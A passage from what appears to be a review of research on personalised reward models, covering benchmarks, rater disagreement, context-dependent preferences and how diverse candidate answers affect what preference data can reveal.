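More specific information works better. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reward models and LLM judges real respondents' answers to the World Values Survey, along with invented style preferences. The best model's accuracy rose from 42% with no profile to about 75% with the full profile of some 200 value statements. It exceeded 99% with only the relevant statements, partly because Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. Much of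 the difficulty therefore lay in finding the relevant statements. The raters were simulated, so these accuracies may not carry over to real people.

Training on a group's behaviour may work better than naming the group. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) studied 6,919 Reddit communities. It gave 17 language models a profile of a community and asked which of about four replies its members had voted for most. The best model was right 40% of the time and the worst 30%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for small communities, presumably because they left less text for the models to learn from.

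Lin and Wei also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the community data. It predicted individuals' answers to social surveys more accurately than the same model prompted with each person's demographic details. But training on so many opinions might improve survey predictions even if the model learned nothing about particular communities. Training a second model with the community profiles shuffled would show how much the profiles contributed.

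### Differences within a country

Using a country label means treating tens of millions of people as one group, an objection the researchers largely accept. Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide the views of minorities within a country, and Yuan and colleagues say that their norms are reference points and shouldn't be used to make assumptions about individuals.

Agarwal and colleagues give a fuller defence of using typical national values as their target. They chose it because social scientists treat culture as a property of populations, from which any individual may differ. Ignoring national tendencies also leaves everyone with the chatbot's existing, mostly Western defaults. They point out that PLURAL keeps each respondent's answers and background, and that the spread of values within each country closely matches the original survey. Other researchers could therefore use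 the data to model individuals.

The defence works for PLURAL as a dataset but not for the country-specific chatbots. Each chatbot was trained on 100 people with conflicting values and had no input to tell them apart, so it is in effect a pooled model for a smaller population.

PLURAL training hardly changed the chatbots on gender equality, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that existing safety training interfered. In some countries, matching the national average more closely would mean saying that men have a stronger right to a job than women. That could give a woman there worse answers when she asks for career advice.

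## Tests with topic, purpose and way of asking

Age, past choices and country describe the rater, so they can't show whether one person's judgement changes with the situation, which is the other half of the context-free assumption. Models can make good use of a stated purpose or criterion, but how often a change of purpose changes what people prefer is much less certain, because language models wrote most of the test data.

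### Preference-reversal data

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset in which only the stated context determines which answer is better. Each item has a prompt, two answers and two contexts, and switching the context reverses which answer is preferred. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, which suits a student in a nutrition class, while the other covers economics, which suits a student preparing for a business competition.

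GPT-4 Turbo generated the items through a long series of prompts designed to produce labels that people would agree with. The context is either a criterion, which is a sentence naming the features that matter, or a scenario, which describes the situation that led to the request. Pitis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on both forms, along with some general preference data, and tested it on 1,000 new items of each form. The table gives accuracy in percent.

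| Model | Criteria, no context | Criteria, with context | Scenarios, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model before this training | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Reward model after this training | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| People (100 items of each form) | – | 97.0 | 95.0 |

Scenarios are harder than criteria because the model has to infer what someone in that situation would want. Training on reversals removed most of this difficulty.

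The 47-point gain is far larger than the gains of about a point from raters' past choices, but the dataset's design guarantees most of it. In every pair, the better answer reverses when the context changes, so a model without the context can only guess. The result shows that a reward model can use context, but the data don't measure how often context reverses people's preferences on ordinary requests. If a user's purpose changed the better answer on 4% of those requests, even a model that understood purposes perfectly would gain at most 4 points.

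The test also gives the model the right context, which a chatbot rarely has. Pitis and colleagues show why this matters by splitting the error in two. Let Δ_c be the true difference in value between two answers in the user's actual context c, let D_c be the model's estimate of that difference, and let D_g be its estimate in the context g that it guesses. Then

|Δ_c − D_g| ≤ |Δ_c − D_c| + |D_c − D_g|.

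The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it were given the context. The second is the extra error from inferring the context wrongly. A more detailed context makes the first term smaller but is harder to infer. At the extreme, the context could be "the user prefers answer B". The judgement would then be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as the original problem.

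### Context added to real choices

The same reward model gained much less on real users' choices. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, which doesn't record why users asked their questions, and had GPT-4 invent a plausible context from each prompt and its two answers. Adding these contexts raised accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%, or nine more correct pairs. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the user had chosen, accuracy reached 90.9%, but the context could then reveal that choice to the reward model. An invented context contains no new information about the user, so a large gain in the first test would have been surprising, and neither test measures how much the user's real purpose would improve accuracy.

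As with past choices, the context helped an LLM judge more than a trained reward model. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 77.1%, which only brought it level with the reward model without context.

Telling the model what the judge was looking for worked better. Pitis and colleagues took two benchmarks whose subsets test different qualities, such as harmlessness or reasoning, and wrote a context for each subset. With these contexts, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9% on the smaller benchmark (222 pairs) and from 83.8% to 87.1% on the larger one (2,985 pairs). This fits the evidence from Anthropic's data that judges choose differently when judging for helpfulness than when judging for harm. But the contexts describe how the benchmark defines a good answer, not a chatbot user's situation.

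Models can also ignore the context. When the instructions asked for bad examples and said to rate poor answers higher, a model that followed them would have mostly disagreed with Chatbot Arena's users. The original reward model still agreed with those users 65% of the time, and the version trained on reversals agreed 52% of the time.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar check to a rater's past choices. It swaps the chosen and rejected labels in some of the examples, keeps only the swaps that should reverse the correct prediction, and counts how often the model's prediction reverses too. The wording of the examples stays the same, so a model that uses them only to learn the task's format should rarely change its prediction. This check would help show whether the gains of LLM judges on PersonalRewardBench come from the rater's choices or from seeing any examples at all.

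### Human judges who know the user's situation

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested whether context changes people's judgements. They collected 3,580 requests from five datasets, including Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o classed 76% of them as open-ended, and three language models agreed that 1,881 needed more context. The models then wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has high blood pressure.

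For each of three pairs of chatbots, people compared answers to 100 requests, with three people judging each comparison. Some judges saw only the request and the answers, and others also saw the context. The chatbots had written these answers without the context. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the majority preferred each chatbot, in the order named, and the rest are ties.

| Chatbots | People, no context | People, with context | LLM judges, no context | LLM judges, with context |
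|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40 and 49 | 41 and 51 | 39 and 53 | 54 and 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59 and 38 | 46 and 36 | 47 and 47 | 45 and 55 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39 and 54 | 37 and 50 | 55 and 39 | 47 and 53 |

The context changed the winner for LLM judges in all three cases, although Claude's original lead was tiny, but it never changed the winner for people. The biggest change for people was in the second row, where ties rose from 4% to 18%. LLM judges almost stopped declaring ties once they had the context. If LLM judges generally react more strongly to context than people do, preference reversals written and labelled by a language model will exaggerate how much context matters to people.

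These percentages could hide changes on individual requests. Each request had its own context, so changes in one chatbot's favour could cancel out changes in the other's. Different people also judged with and without context, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have changed their mind.

Agreement between people rose by 2.7 to 5.3 points when they saw the context, but none of these increases was statistically significant. People who saw the context also had to check each answer against every follow-up question before choosing, and this checklist might have increased agreement by itself.

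Context had a larger effect when the chatbots also received it. With answers written for the user's situation, people preferred GPT-4o to Gemini by 53% to 33% and Gemma to Jamba by 49% to 34%, reversing both earlier results. Because the answers had changed, this shows that some chatbots adapt to context better than others. It also suggests that a context-aware reward model is of little use if none of the candidate answers fits the situation.

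### Later benchmarks

Newer benchmarks test whether chatbots recognise when a preference applies. *CUPID* (2025) gives the chatbot a simulated history in which one user wants different things depending on a "context factor", such as the person, place or tool involved. The chatbot has to infer from the user's earlier feedback which preference goes with which factor. Each session has exactly one factor, so the pattern is clearer than it would be in real life.

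In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that store a user's preferences and write to other people on the user's behalf. Someone who enjoys jokes in conversation, for example, may not want any in a letter to the bank. Even leading models often applied preferences where they were inappropriate, and the models that followed preferences most faithfully made this mistake most often. Better reasoning and instructions to be selective didn't fully solve the problem.

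*PairPref* (2026) keeps the preference, the request and four possible replies the same, and changes only the situation. The chatbot should follow the preference in one situation and set it aside in the other. A model that ignores the situation picks the same reply both times, so it must get at least one wrong.

All three benchmarks assume that people's wishes change with the situation and test whether models adjust. They therefore provide no evidence about how often wishes change, but they show a risk in conditioning on the rater alone. A reward model that learns a user's tastes well and applies them everywhere could do worse in some situations than one with no information about the user.

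*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), a paper on robots, argues that context changes how much each feature matters while a person's underlying preference stays the same. For example, someone who always puts safety before speed will want a robot to keep away from a stove only when the stove is hot. In tests with simulated users, modelling the effect of context separately from the underlying preference took a tenth as many preference queries as earlier methods to reach the same accuracy. If people's preferences for AI answers work this way, a reward model could learn what matters in each situation from everyone's data and would need only a few choices from one person to learn their priorities.

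### What the prompt reveals about the rater

Besides showing the topic, a prompt carries information about the rater when raters write their own, as in PRISM.

Suppose one group chooses warm answers 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses them 20% of the time. If both groups ask the same questions, a pooled model is right half the time, and knowing the group adds 30 points. Now suppose that 70% of the people who ask about religion belong to the first group. Warm answers then win 62% of the time on that topic. Because the topic partly predicts the group, the pooled model reaches 62% without the group label, and adding the label gains only 18 points.

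In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found more statistically significant associations between participants' backgrounds and the topics they discussed than chance would produce. In their regressions, women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, and people from every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did.

Another analysis suggests that most of the links are weak, even though they are statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues grouped prompts with nearly the same meaning and compared the demographic mix of each group with that of a random sample of the same size. In 84% of the groups, the mix was at least as diverse as expected. It is therefore usually hard to infer someone's age or ethnicity from what they asked.

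A prompt can reveal a person's opinions much more directly. One PRISM rater wrote that the government should ban abortion, and another that abortion is a right. A reward model can use either sentence to predict which answers the rater will like, without a profile. Opinions may also be more useful than demographics, since a person's position on a political issue predicted their approval of AI answers better than their age or sex did. Personal information may add so little to pooled models on PRISM partly because the prompts already reveal raters' opinions. It could add more when raters judge prompts that somebody else wrote.

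Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when their prompts were nearly identical, so the prompt doesn't explain all of the variation. Some of it may come from inconsistent scoring, since individual PRISM raters sometimes gave very different scores to the same exchange.

PRISM's three conversation types provide some evidence on whether the situation affects ratings. Among 1,246 people who had the same number of conversations of each type, the chatbot Zephyr 7B ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. The same people took part in both types, so differences between raters can't explain this. But the chatbots may have been good at different subjects, in which case the raters could have applied the same standards throughout.

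A better test would compare what each rater said they valued across the three conversation types, to see whether their priorities shift with the situation. After each conversation, raters rated how much seven qualities, such as factual accuracy, had mattered to their choice. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) links the priorities people stated before the conversations to their scores for 29,347 opening answers.

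### Three subject areas in Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. It is unrelated to the similarly named PersonalRewardBench. Each question comes from a different user and has a rubric listing what that user wanted from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it, and the reward model has to pick the one that followed it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

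| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no user information | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| InternLM2 7B reward model, no user information | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Classifier using only common function words | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with the rubric | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

No model without the rubric reached 76% in any subject. Arts was the hardest subject for 16 of the 17 off-the-shelf models. This may be because tastes in the arts are more personal and so harder to guess, or because the arts rubrics have less in common with general good advice. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, and many of the differences between subjects are small by comparison.

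Ma and colleagues explain that models with no information about the user do much better than chance because personal rubrics overlap with what most people want. One rubric, for example, included communicating with a supervisor, which is sensible advice for almost anyone with a problem at work.

Differences in general quality probably contributed too. Human evaluators scored the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than the chosen ones on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, on a five-point scale. A gap of this size could help a general reward model choose correctly, although Ma and colleagues treat the two sets as similar in quality. Style also distinguishes some chosen answers from rejected ones. A simple classifier that counts words such as "the" and "of" was right 61% to 65% of the time after training on part of the benchmark.

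Giving models the user's history had mixed results. Accuracy usually fell when Ma and colleagues put raw histories into the prompts of off-the-shelf models. Turning each history into a predicted rubric beforehand recovered most of the loss and often led to a gain. Among reward models trained for the test, adding a profile improved 12 of 15 results with an 8-billion-parameter base model. With a 3-billion-parameter base, it reduced the accuracy of the two strongest methods by 1 to 3 points.

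Gemini scores more than 20 points higher with the rubric than without it, which is the most that knowing the user's wishes could add here. The size of this gap depends largely on how the answers were written, as in the preference-reversal data. The gap also combines the effects of the person and the situation. Each user has only one question, so nobody can tell whether a rubric reflects lasting tastes or what the user needed that day.

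### Ratings, rankings and wording

The way researchers ask for a judgement is also part of the situation. PRISM's raters scored each answer, while Community Alignment's raters chose between answers, so differences between results on the two datasets may partly reflect how the raters were asked.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 people rate answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare the same answers in pairs. The ratings and comparisons gave the same result, either the same preferred answer or a tie, for only 40.6% of the 500 pairs.

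The conflict is milder than this suggests. In 45% of cases, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and in only 14% did they pick opposite winners. When both picked a winner, they agreed 66% of the time. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. That agreement was 62.7%, and agreement between ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, is about 63%. Much of the conflict may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people. The method probably still matters somewhat, because combined judgements should agree better than those of a single person.

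GPT-3.5 judged the answers using both methods, so its results come closer to testing a single rater. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same answer only about 62% of the time, but a language model's inconsistency is weak evidence about people.

The way people judged the answers also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with another chatbot's, the win rate rose by 5.3 points with the ratings model and 11.2 with the comparisons model. When people rated the answers instead, the increases were 5.0 and 4.3 points, so the comparisons model lost its advantage.

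One problem with ratings is that people use scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found this even among experts making aesthetic judgements. Their average scores ranged from 2.3 to 3.7 on a five-point scale, and they agreed more closely when comparing items in pairs. The medium may also matter. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared ratings of text and audio and found smaller score gaps between preferred and rejected answers in audio.

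The wording of a request can change its rating. Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings from 100 people who scored how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words, and a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. But nobody rated the same wording twice, so some of these differences may be ordinary inconsistency.

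### Situational facts that datasets leave out

PRISM, Community Alignment, DICES and CoVal don't record why the person wanted the answer, how much time they had to read it, what they planned to do with it or who else would see it. Ghafouri and colleagues add that most widely used preference datasets lack repeated items, alternative wordings and information about timing.

Measuring the effect of purpose would require the same person to judge the same two answers for two different purposes, then again for one of those purposes. The repeat is essential because people sometimes change their choice even when the purpose stays the same, as they did in 32% of the repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If 35% of choices changed when the purpose changed, purpose would explain very little. Reliably detecting an increase from 32% to 42% would take about 360 pairs of judgements with the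 same purpose and 360 with different purposes, or somewhat more if each person supplied several pairs.

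## Controlled experiments on what sets the size of the gain

Reported gains from conditioning range from nothing to tens of points, and the studies differ in too many ways for a simple comparison to explain why. Two sets of experiments come closer. Dong and colleagues trained the same methods on raters who disagree a little and raters who disagree a lot. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, changed the candidate answers but kept the prompts and the judge the same.

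### Raters who disagree more or less

Dong and colleagues chose three datasets:

- P-SOUPS has simulated raters with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. A language model wrote the answers to suit different combinations of these tastes.
- Personal-LLM has eight simulated raters, each of them an existing reward model.
- The Reddit data contain people's choices between two summaries of a post. Dong and colleagues used the five people who had judged the most.

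They measured disagreement in three ways. A pair counts as contested if its raters were not unanimous, and as highly contested if at least 30% of them went against the majority. The third measure is how often each rater sided with the majority.

| Dataset | Raters | Contested pairs | Highly contested pairs | Raters' agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated | 100% | 98% | 51% to 59% |
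| Personal-LLM | 8, simulated | 87% | 16% | 33% to 93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81% to 87% |

Noise alone can't explain the low agreement in P-SOUPS, which Dong and colleagues say could come from either conflicting preferences or noise. A rater's own vote counts towards the majority, so even six raters who chose at random would side with the majority 66% of the time on average. Agreement of 51% to 59% requires raters who reliably choose opposite answers, which is how the dataset's creators designed them.

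Dong and colleagues then compared eight methods, using Llama 2 7B as the base model for those that needed training. The table shows each method's average pairwise accuracy, in percent, with the largest training sets. The personal vector method, from Li and colleagues, learns a vector for each rater alongside a generic one.

| Method | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 51 | 62 | 65 |
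| Three similar past choices in the prompt | 48 | 51 | 49 |
| Pooled reward model | 49 | 74 | 64 |
| Rater's ID in the prompt | 50 | 72 | 61 |
| VPL | 62 | 74 | 64 |
| GPO | 51 | 81 | 59 |
| Separate reward model for each rater | 80 | 86 | 62 |
| Personal vector | 86 | 88 | 68 |

The best method beat the pooled model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on Personal-LLM and 4 on the summaries. Dong and colleagues report a largest difference between methods of 36%, which matches the gap on P-SOUPS between the method that uses a personal vector and the one that puts the rater's ID in the prompt. The methods scored much closer together on the summaries, except the one that retrieved past choices, which did no better than chance on any dataset. They suspect that a 7-billion-parameter model is too weak to learn tastes from examples in its prompt.

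The method mattered about as much as the dataset. A rater's ID and a rater's vector both identify the rater, but on P-SOUPS, conditioning on the ID left accuracy at 50%, while conditioning on the vector raised it to 86%. If conditioning produces no gain, the model may have received useful information in a form it couldn't learn from.

### Disagreement and inconsistency

The Reddit summaries have more highly contested pairs than Personal-LLM (27% against 16%) but a much smaller gain, so the gain does not simply grow with the amount of disagreement. This is probably because some disagreement between people is inconsistency, which no information about the rater can predict.

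Suppose five people all prefer the same summary on half of the pairs, and on the other half they see no difference and each picks at random. They would disagree on 47% of the pairs and split three to two on 31%, and each would side with the majority 84% of the time. These figures are close to the real ones (49%, 27% and 81% to 87%), even though the five people have identical tastes. The best possible model would predict their choices correctly 75% of the time, and knowing who the rater was would not improve its accuracy.

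The Reddit raters probably differ somewhat, since the personal vector gained 4 points. The example shows only that measures of disagreement can't separate differences in taste from chance. Simulated raters are perfectly consistent, so none of their disagreement is due to chance, and large gains on P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM are much easier to achieve.

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between the pooled model's accuracy and the raters' self-consistency. It is 51 points on P-SOUPS and 26 on Personal-LLM. Nobody knows how consistent the Reddit raters are. Dong and colleagues doubt that people exceed 90% self-consistency, which would make the room at most 26 points, the same as on Personal-LLM. If the Reddit raters were only as consistent as the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, whose retest agreement implied a ceiling of 68% to 80%, the room would be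 4 to 16 points. The gap also includes errors that a better pooled model would fix, so it is an upper limit on what personalisation could add.

### How researchers set the disagreement in simulated data

The Personal-LLM data come from Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*. They collected answers to 10,402 prompts from eight strong chatbots, so that the answers would differ in ways that divide people and not in basic quality. They then scored every answer with ten existing reward models. A simulated rater i scores an answer by the weighted average

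R_i(x, y) = w_i1 RM_1(x, y) + … + w_i10 RM_10(x, y),

where RM_1 to RM_10 are the ten reward models and the weights are random. One setting controls how similar the weights are across raters. At one extreme, almost every rater copies a single reward model, and at the other, they all use much the same mixture and agree with one another. By choosing this setting, a researcher also chooses how much a personalised method could gain.

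With Zollo and colleagues' settings, a majority of 1,000 simulated raters chose the same answer on only about half of the prompts. When the researchers instead gave one reward model 1,000 written personas, a majority of the personas chose the same answer on close to 90% of prompts. A benchmark built from personas would therefore leave much less room for a gain, even with the same prompts and answers.

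Neither version measures how much people disagree. Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated raters' answers with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The match was 0.839, where 1 is perfect, which was higher than for any language model in an earlier study. But it was almost the same for Black and white Americans (0.833 and 0.832) and for people earning under $30,000 and over $100,000 (0.838 and 0.831). The match may mostly reflect how widely the simulated answers spread. Zollo and colleagues present their raters as a testbed for developing methods and don't claim that the raters behave like people.

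Dong and colleagues also had far more data per rater than PRISM provides. They trained on up to 100,000 comparisons from Personal-LLM. Even if that is the total for all eight raters, each supplied about 12,500, while a typical person in PRISM supplied around 20.

Too little data can't fully explain the small gains on human data, though. In a separate test with new simulated raters, GPO reached 83% accuracy after 30 comparisons from each, compared with 74% for the pooled model. After 100 comparisons it reached 85%, the same as separate models trained on the full data. On PRISM, which has nearly as many comparisons per person, GPO had shown no gain over a pooled model with equal training data. The simulated raters are easier to learn from, probably because their choices are consistent and because a new rater closely resembles a mixture of the old ones.

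### The rater whom the pooled model fails

Averages hide how unevenly the gains fall. The next table gives accuracy in percent for each simulated rater in Personal-LLM.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 83 | 82 | 82 | 78 | 86 | 73 | 58 | 35 |
| Separate reward models | 87 | 80 | 77 | 80 | 89 | 89 | 73 | 71 |
| Personal vector | 90 | 83 | 85 | 88 | 86 | 95 | 88 | 57 |

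Rater 8 agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs, which makes this rater a minority user by Dong and colleagues' definition (below 50%). The pooled model predicted the rater's choices correctly 35% of the time, so reversing every prediction would have given 65%. A separate model raised accuracy to 71%, while the personal vector raised it to 57%. The personal vector may have helped less because half of its training objective typically goes to fitting a generic vector to everyone's choices, and this rater usually disagrees with the majority.

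Raters 6, 7 and 8 account for more than three-quarters of the personal vector's total gain over the pooled model. The other five raters gained 4 points on average. Separate models did slightly worse than the pooled model for raters 2 and 3.

Li and colleagues give a simple reason why a pooled model fails minorities most. Suppose a share m of raters belongs to the majority, and the two groups choose the first answer with probabilities p_maj and p_min. The pooled probability is m · p_maj + (1 − m) · p_min. Its distance from the minority's true preference is therefore

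m · |p_maj − p_min|,

and its distance from the majority's is (1 − m) · |p_maj − p_min|. With seven raters against one and a difference of 60 points between them, the pooled estimate is off by 52.5 points for the one and 7.5 points for the seven. The larger the majority, the worse the estimate for everyone else.

The argument holds for any group that disagrees, but the size of the effect in this experiment comes from one unusual reward model. None of the five Reddit raters was a minority by this definition, and someone who disagrees with most people about religion but agrees with them about recipes wouldn't be a minority either. Conditioning doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since the rater-specific models in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* also did better for people with popular opinions.

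### Losses on safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also tested whether learning personal tastes damages a reward model's other abilities. They took an off-the-shelf model that was good at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers, trained it further on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. They report declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests, which they call a "personalization tax", but their detailed results suggest a cause other than personalization. The table gives accuracy in percent.

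| Further training on | Safety, pooled | Safety, separate models | Reasoning, pooled | Reasoning, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (off the shelf) | 92 | 92 | 84 | 84 |
| Reddit summaries | 87 | 93 | 83 | 84 |
| Personal-LLM | 83 | 88 | 75 | 83 |
| P-SOUPS | 70 | 82 | 58 | 77 |

The pooled model, which has no information about the rater, lost more than the separate models on every dataset. On P-SOUPS it lost 22 points on safety, 26 on reasoning and 31 on an easier test of chat quality, compared with 10, 7 and 20 for the separate models. Further training on these data seems to cause these losses, and giving each rater their own model reduces them. The pooled model may lose more because contradictory labels push it towards random scores, erasing some of what it had learned before.

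*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) provides better evidence that personal information itself can weaken safety, though it tests chatbots that remember their users, not reward models. It compares chatbots that have stored memories with the same kind of chatbot without any. Harmless memories made the chatbots more likely to comply with harmful requests in most categories. Safety fell most in systems that stored detailed episodes from past conversations and least in one that stored more abstract summaries.

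### When the candidate answers are too alike

Raters can't reveal a difference in taste if the answers in front of them don't differ in that respect. The formula for shared components with personal weights makes this precise. For rater i, the difference between the scores of two answers is

w_i1 [R_1(x, y1) − R_1(x, y2)] + … + w_iB [R_B(x, y1) − R_B(x, y2)].

If component 1 is religiosity and both answers are secular, the first bracket is zero, so the rater's choice carries no information about w_i1, however religious the rater is. Personalisation therefore needs answers that differ as well as raters who differ. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) works out how much raters must differ for personalisation to succeed with models of this kind.

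Alongside their survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the same everyday prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same two value dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational and survival versus self-expression. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. When a model was sampled four times, at least one answer expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and at least one expressed survival values in only 30%. Making the models choose words more randomly didn't reliably widen the range. Answers were a little more varied in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

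Zhang and colleagues say that the models' answers align with only 41% of human preferences. They counted the other 59% of people as unaligned because those people scored as more traditional or more survival-oriented than any model. This probably overstates the mismatch, because each person's score is based on a handful of choices and leaves out the default answer. Americans picked the default more often than not, which suggests that many people are content with it even when they can choose others.

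Other evidence on uniformity is mixed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that each model repeats itself and that different models produce similar ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, rechecked its main results and found them weaker than stated. The original paper counted two answers as convergent if their similarity exceeded 0.8, but 20% to 32% of answer pairs with clearly different ideas also passed that threshold because they responded to the same prompt. Some excess similarity remained, and no one had measured how similar answers written by people would be.

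Even so, the answers can be similar enough to spoil a preference dataset. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 85% of the answers that offered a single metaphor compared time to a river. Four answers drawn at random from that pool would all compare time to a river 52% of the time, leaving a rater who dislikes river metaphors no way to show it.

### Four deliberately different answers

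As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. They do this by instructing a model once to give four answers "that represent diverse values", instead of asking it the same question four times. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction names neither value.

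Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this makes preferences easier to learn. They paired each of about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidate answers: four ordinary answers from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four deliberately different answers from Llama 3.3 70B. For each of the four values, a judge based on GPT-4o picked the answer that expressed it most. The researchers trained chatbots on these choices, and the same judge compared the trained chatbots' answers with those of the untrained chatbot. A win rate of 50% means that training changed nothing.

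The table shows win rates in percent for DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on the choices. The 8B chatbot's rate comes first, followed by the 70B chatbot's.

| Value the judge preferred | Ordinary answers, one model | PRISM's original answers | Deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53 and 51 | 53 and 52 | 70 and 64 |
| Traditional | 49 and 50 | 56 and 53 | 81 and 82 |
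| Self-expression | 68 and 59 | 63 and 62 | 96 and 87 |
| Survival | 51 and 58 | 62 and 60 | 81 and 85 |

Across these eight results, the average was 55% with ordinary answers, 58% with PRISM's and 81% with deliberately different answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried two other kinds of training. With deliberately different answers, most of the trained chatbots' win rates were between 70% and 90%, except for secular-rational values, which the untrained chatbots already favoured. Putting ten example choices in the prompt worked much less well for every value except self-expression.

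The first and last columns give the cleanest comparison, because the same model wrote both sets of answers to the same prompts. PRISM's original answers were also limited to 50 words, which gave the chatbots less room to express any values. Still, using 21 models instead of one made only a small difference, so adding more chatbots to a preference dataset may do little to widen the choice of answers.

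The LLM judge, rather than people, supplied every label in this experiment, and it also graded the results. It matched hand labels on 86% of comparisons for one dimension and 78% for the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that its errors don't affect the main conclusion, since they are testing whether training can recover the preferences in the judge's labels, whatever those are. That argument is reasonable for the failure with ordinary answers. The success with diverse answers is less general, as they acknowledge, because they asked for answers with diverse values and then tested only preferences about values. The judge's labels also depended only on values, while a religious person may still choose a secular answer that is clearer or more useful.

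The experiment measured how far a chatbot's answers moved, not how well a reward model predicted choices. To connect the two with made-up numbers, suppose that knowing a rater's group helps only on comparisons between a traditional and a secular answer, where it adds 30 points to the reward model's accuracy. With the same raters, the overall gain would be 4.5 points if 15% of comparisons were of this kind and 18 points if 60% were.

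Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench so that the two responses in every pair differ in how well they meet the user's wishes. Giving reward models those wishes raised their scores by more than 20 points.

### Similar answers or similar people

The missing gains on PRISM therefore have at least two possible explanations. The raters may want much the same things, or the answers may have been too alike for the raters' differences to show. The answers should be most alike after the opening turn, when both come from the same chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues describe. Zhang and colleagues used only opening turns, so their experiment covers the part of the data where the answers are more varied.

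Eldagla and colleagues found no gains on Community Alignment, even though almost all of its candidate answers are deliberately different and their 200 raters had a median of 225 pairs each, more than ten times as many as in PRISM. This suggests that similar answers are not the main obstacle. Restricting the test to the 37 raters with at least 250 pairs didn't help, and neither did removing the penalty that keeps personal deviations small. For raters outside the training data, learning a personal deviation from five pairs reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, and the loss shrank towards zero with more pairs.

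Besides adding artificial preferences to PRISM, they tested their method on 60 simulated raters who all judged the same answers to prompts from Community Alignment. Predictions of a rater's choices were 40 points more accurate when they used that rater's own fitted preferences instead of another rater's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

This makes similar answers a less convincing explanation for PRISM, but doesn't rule it out. Eldagla and colleagues kept only the English conversations, which excludes nearly everyone in France, Italy and Brazil. They also used frozen embeddings, which may barely differ between a traditional and a secular answer. The simulated raters chose consistently, with near-ties removed, so a similar preference would be harder to detect in less consistent people.

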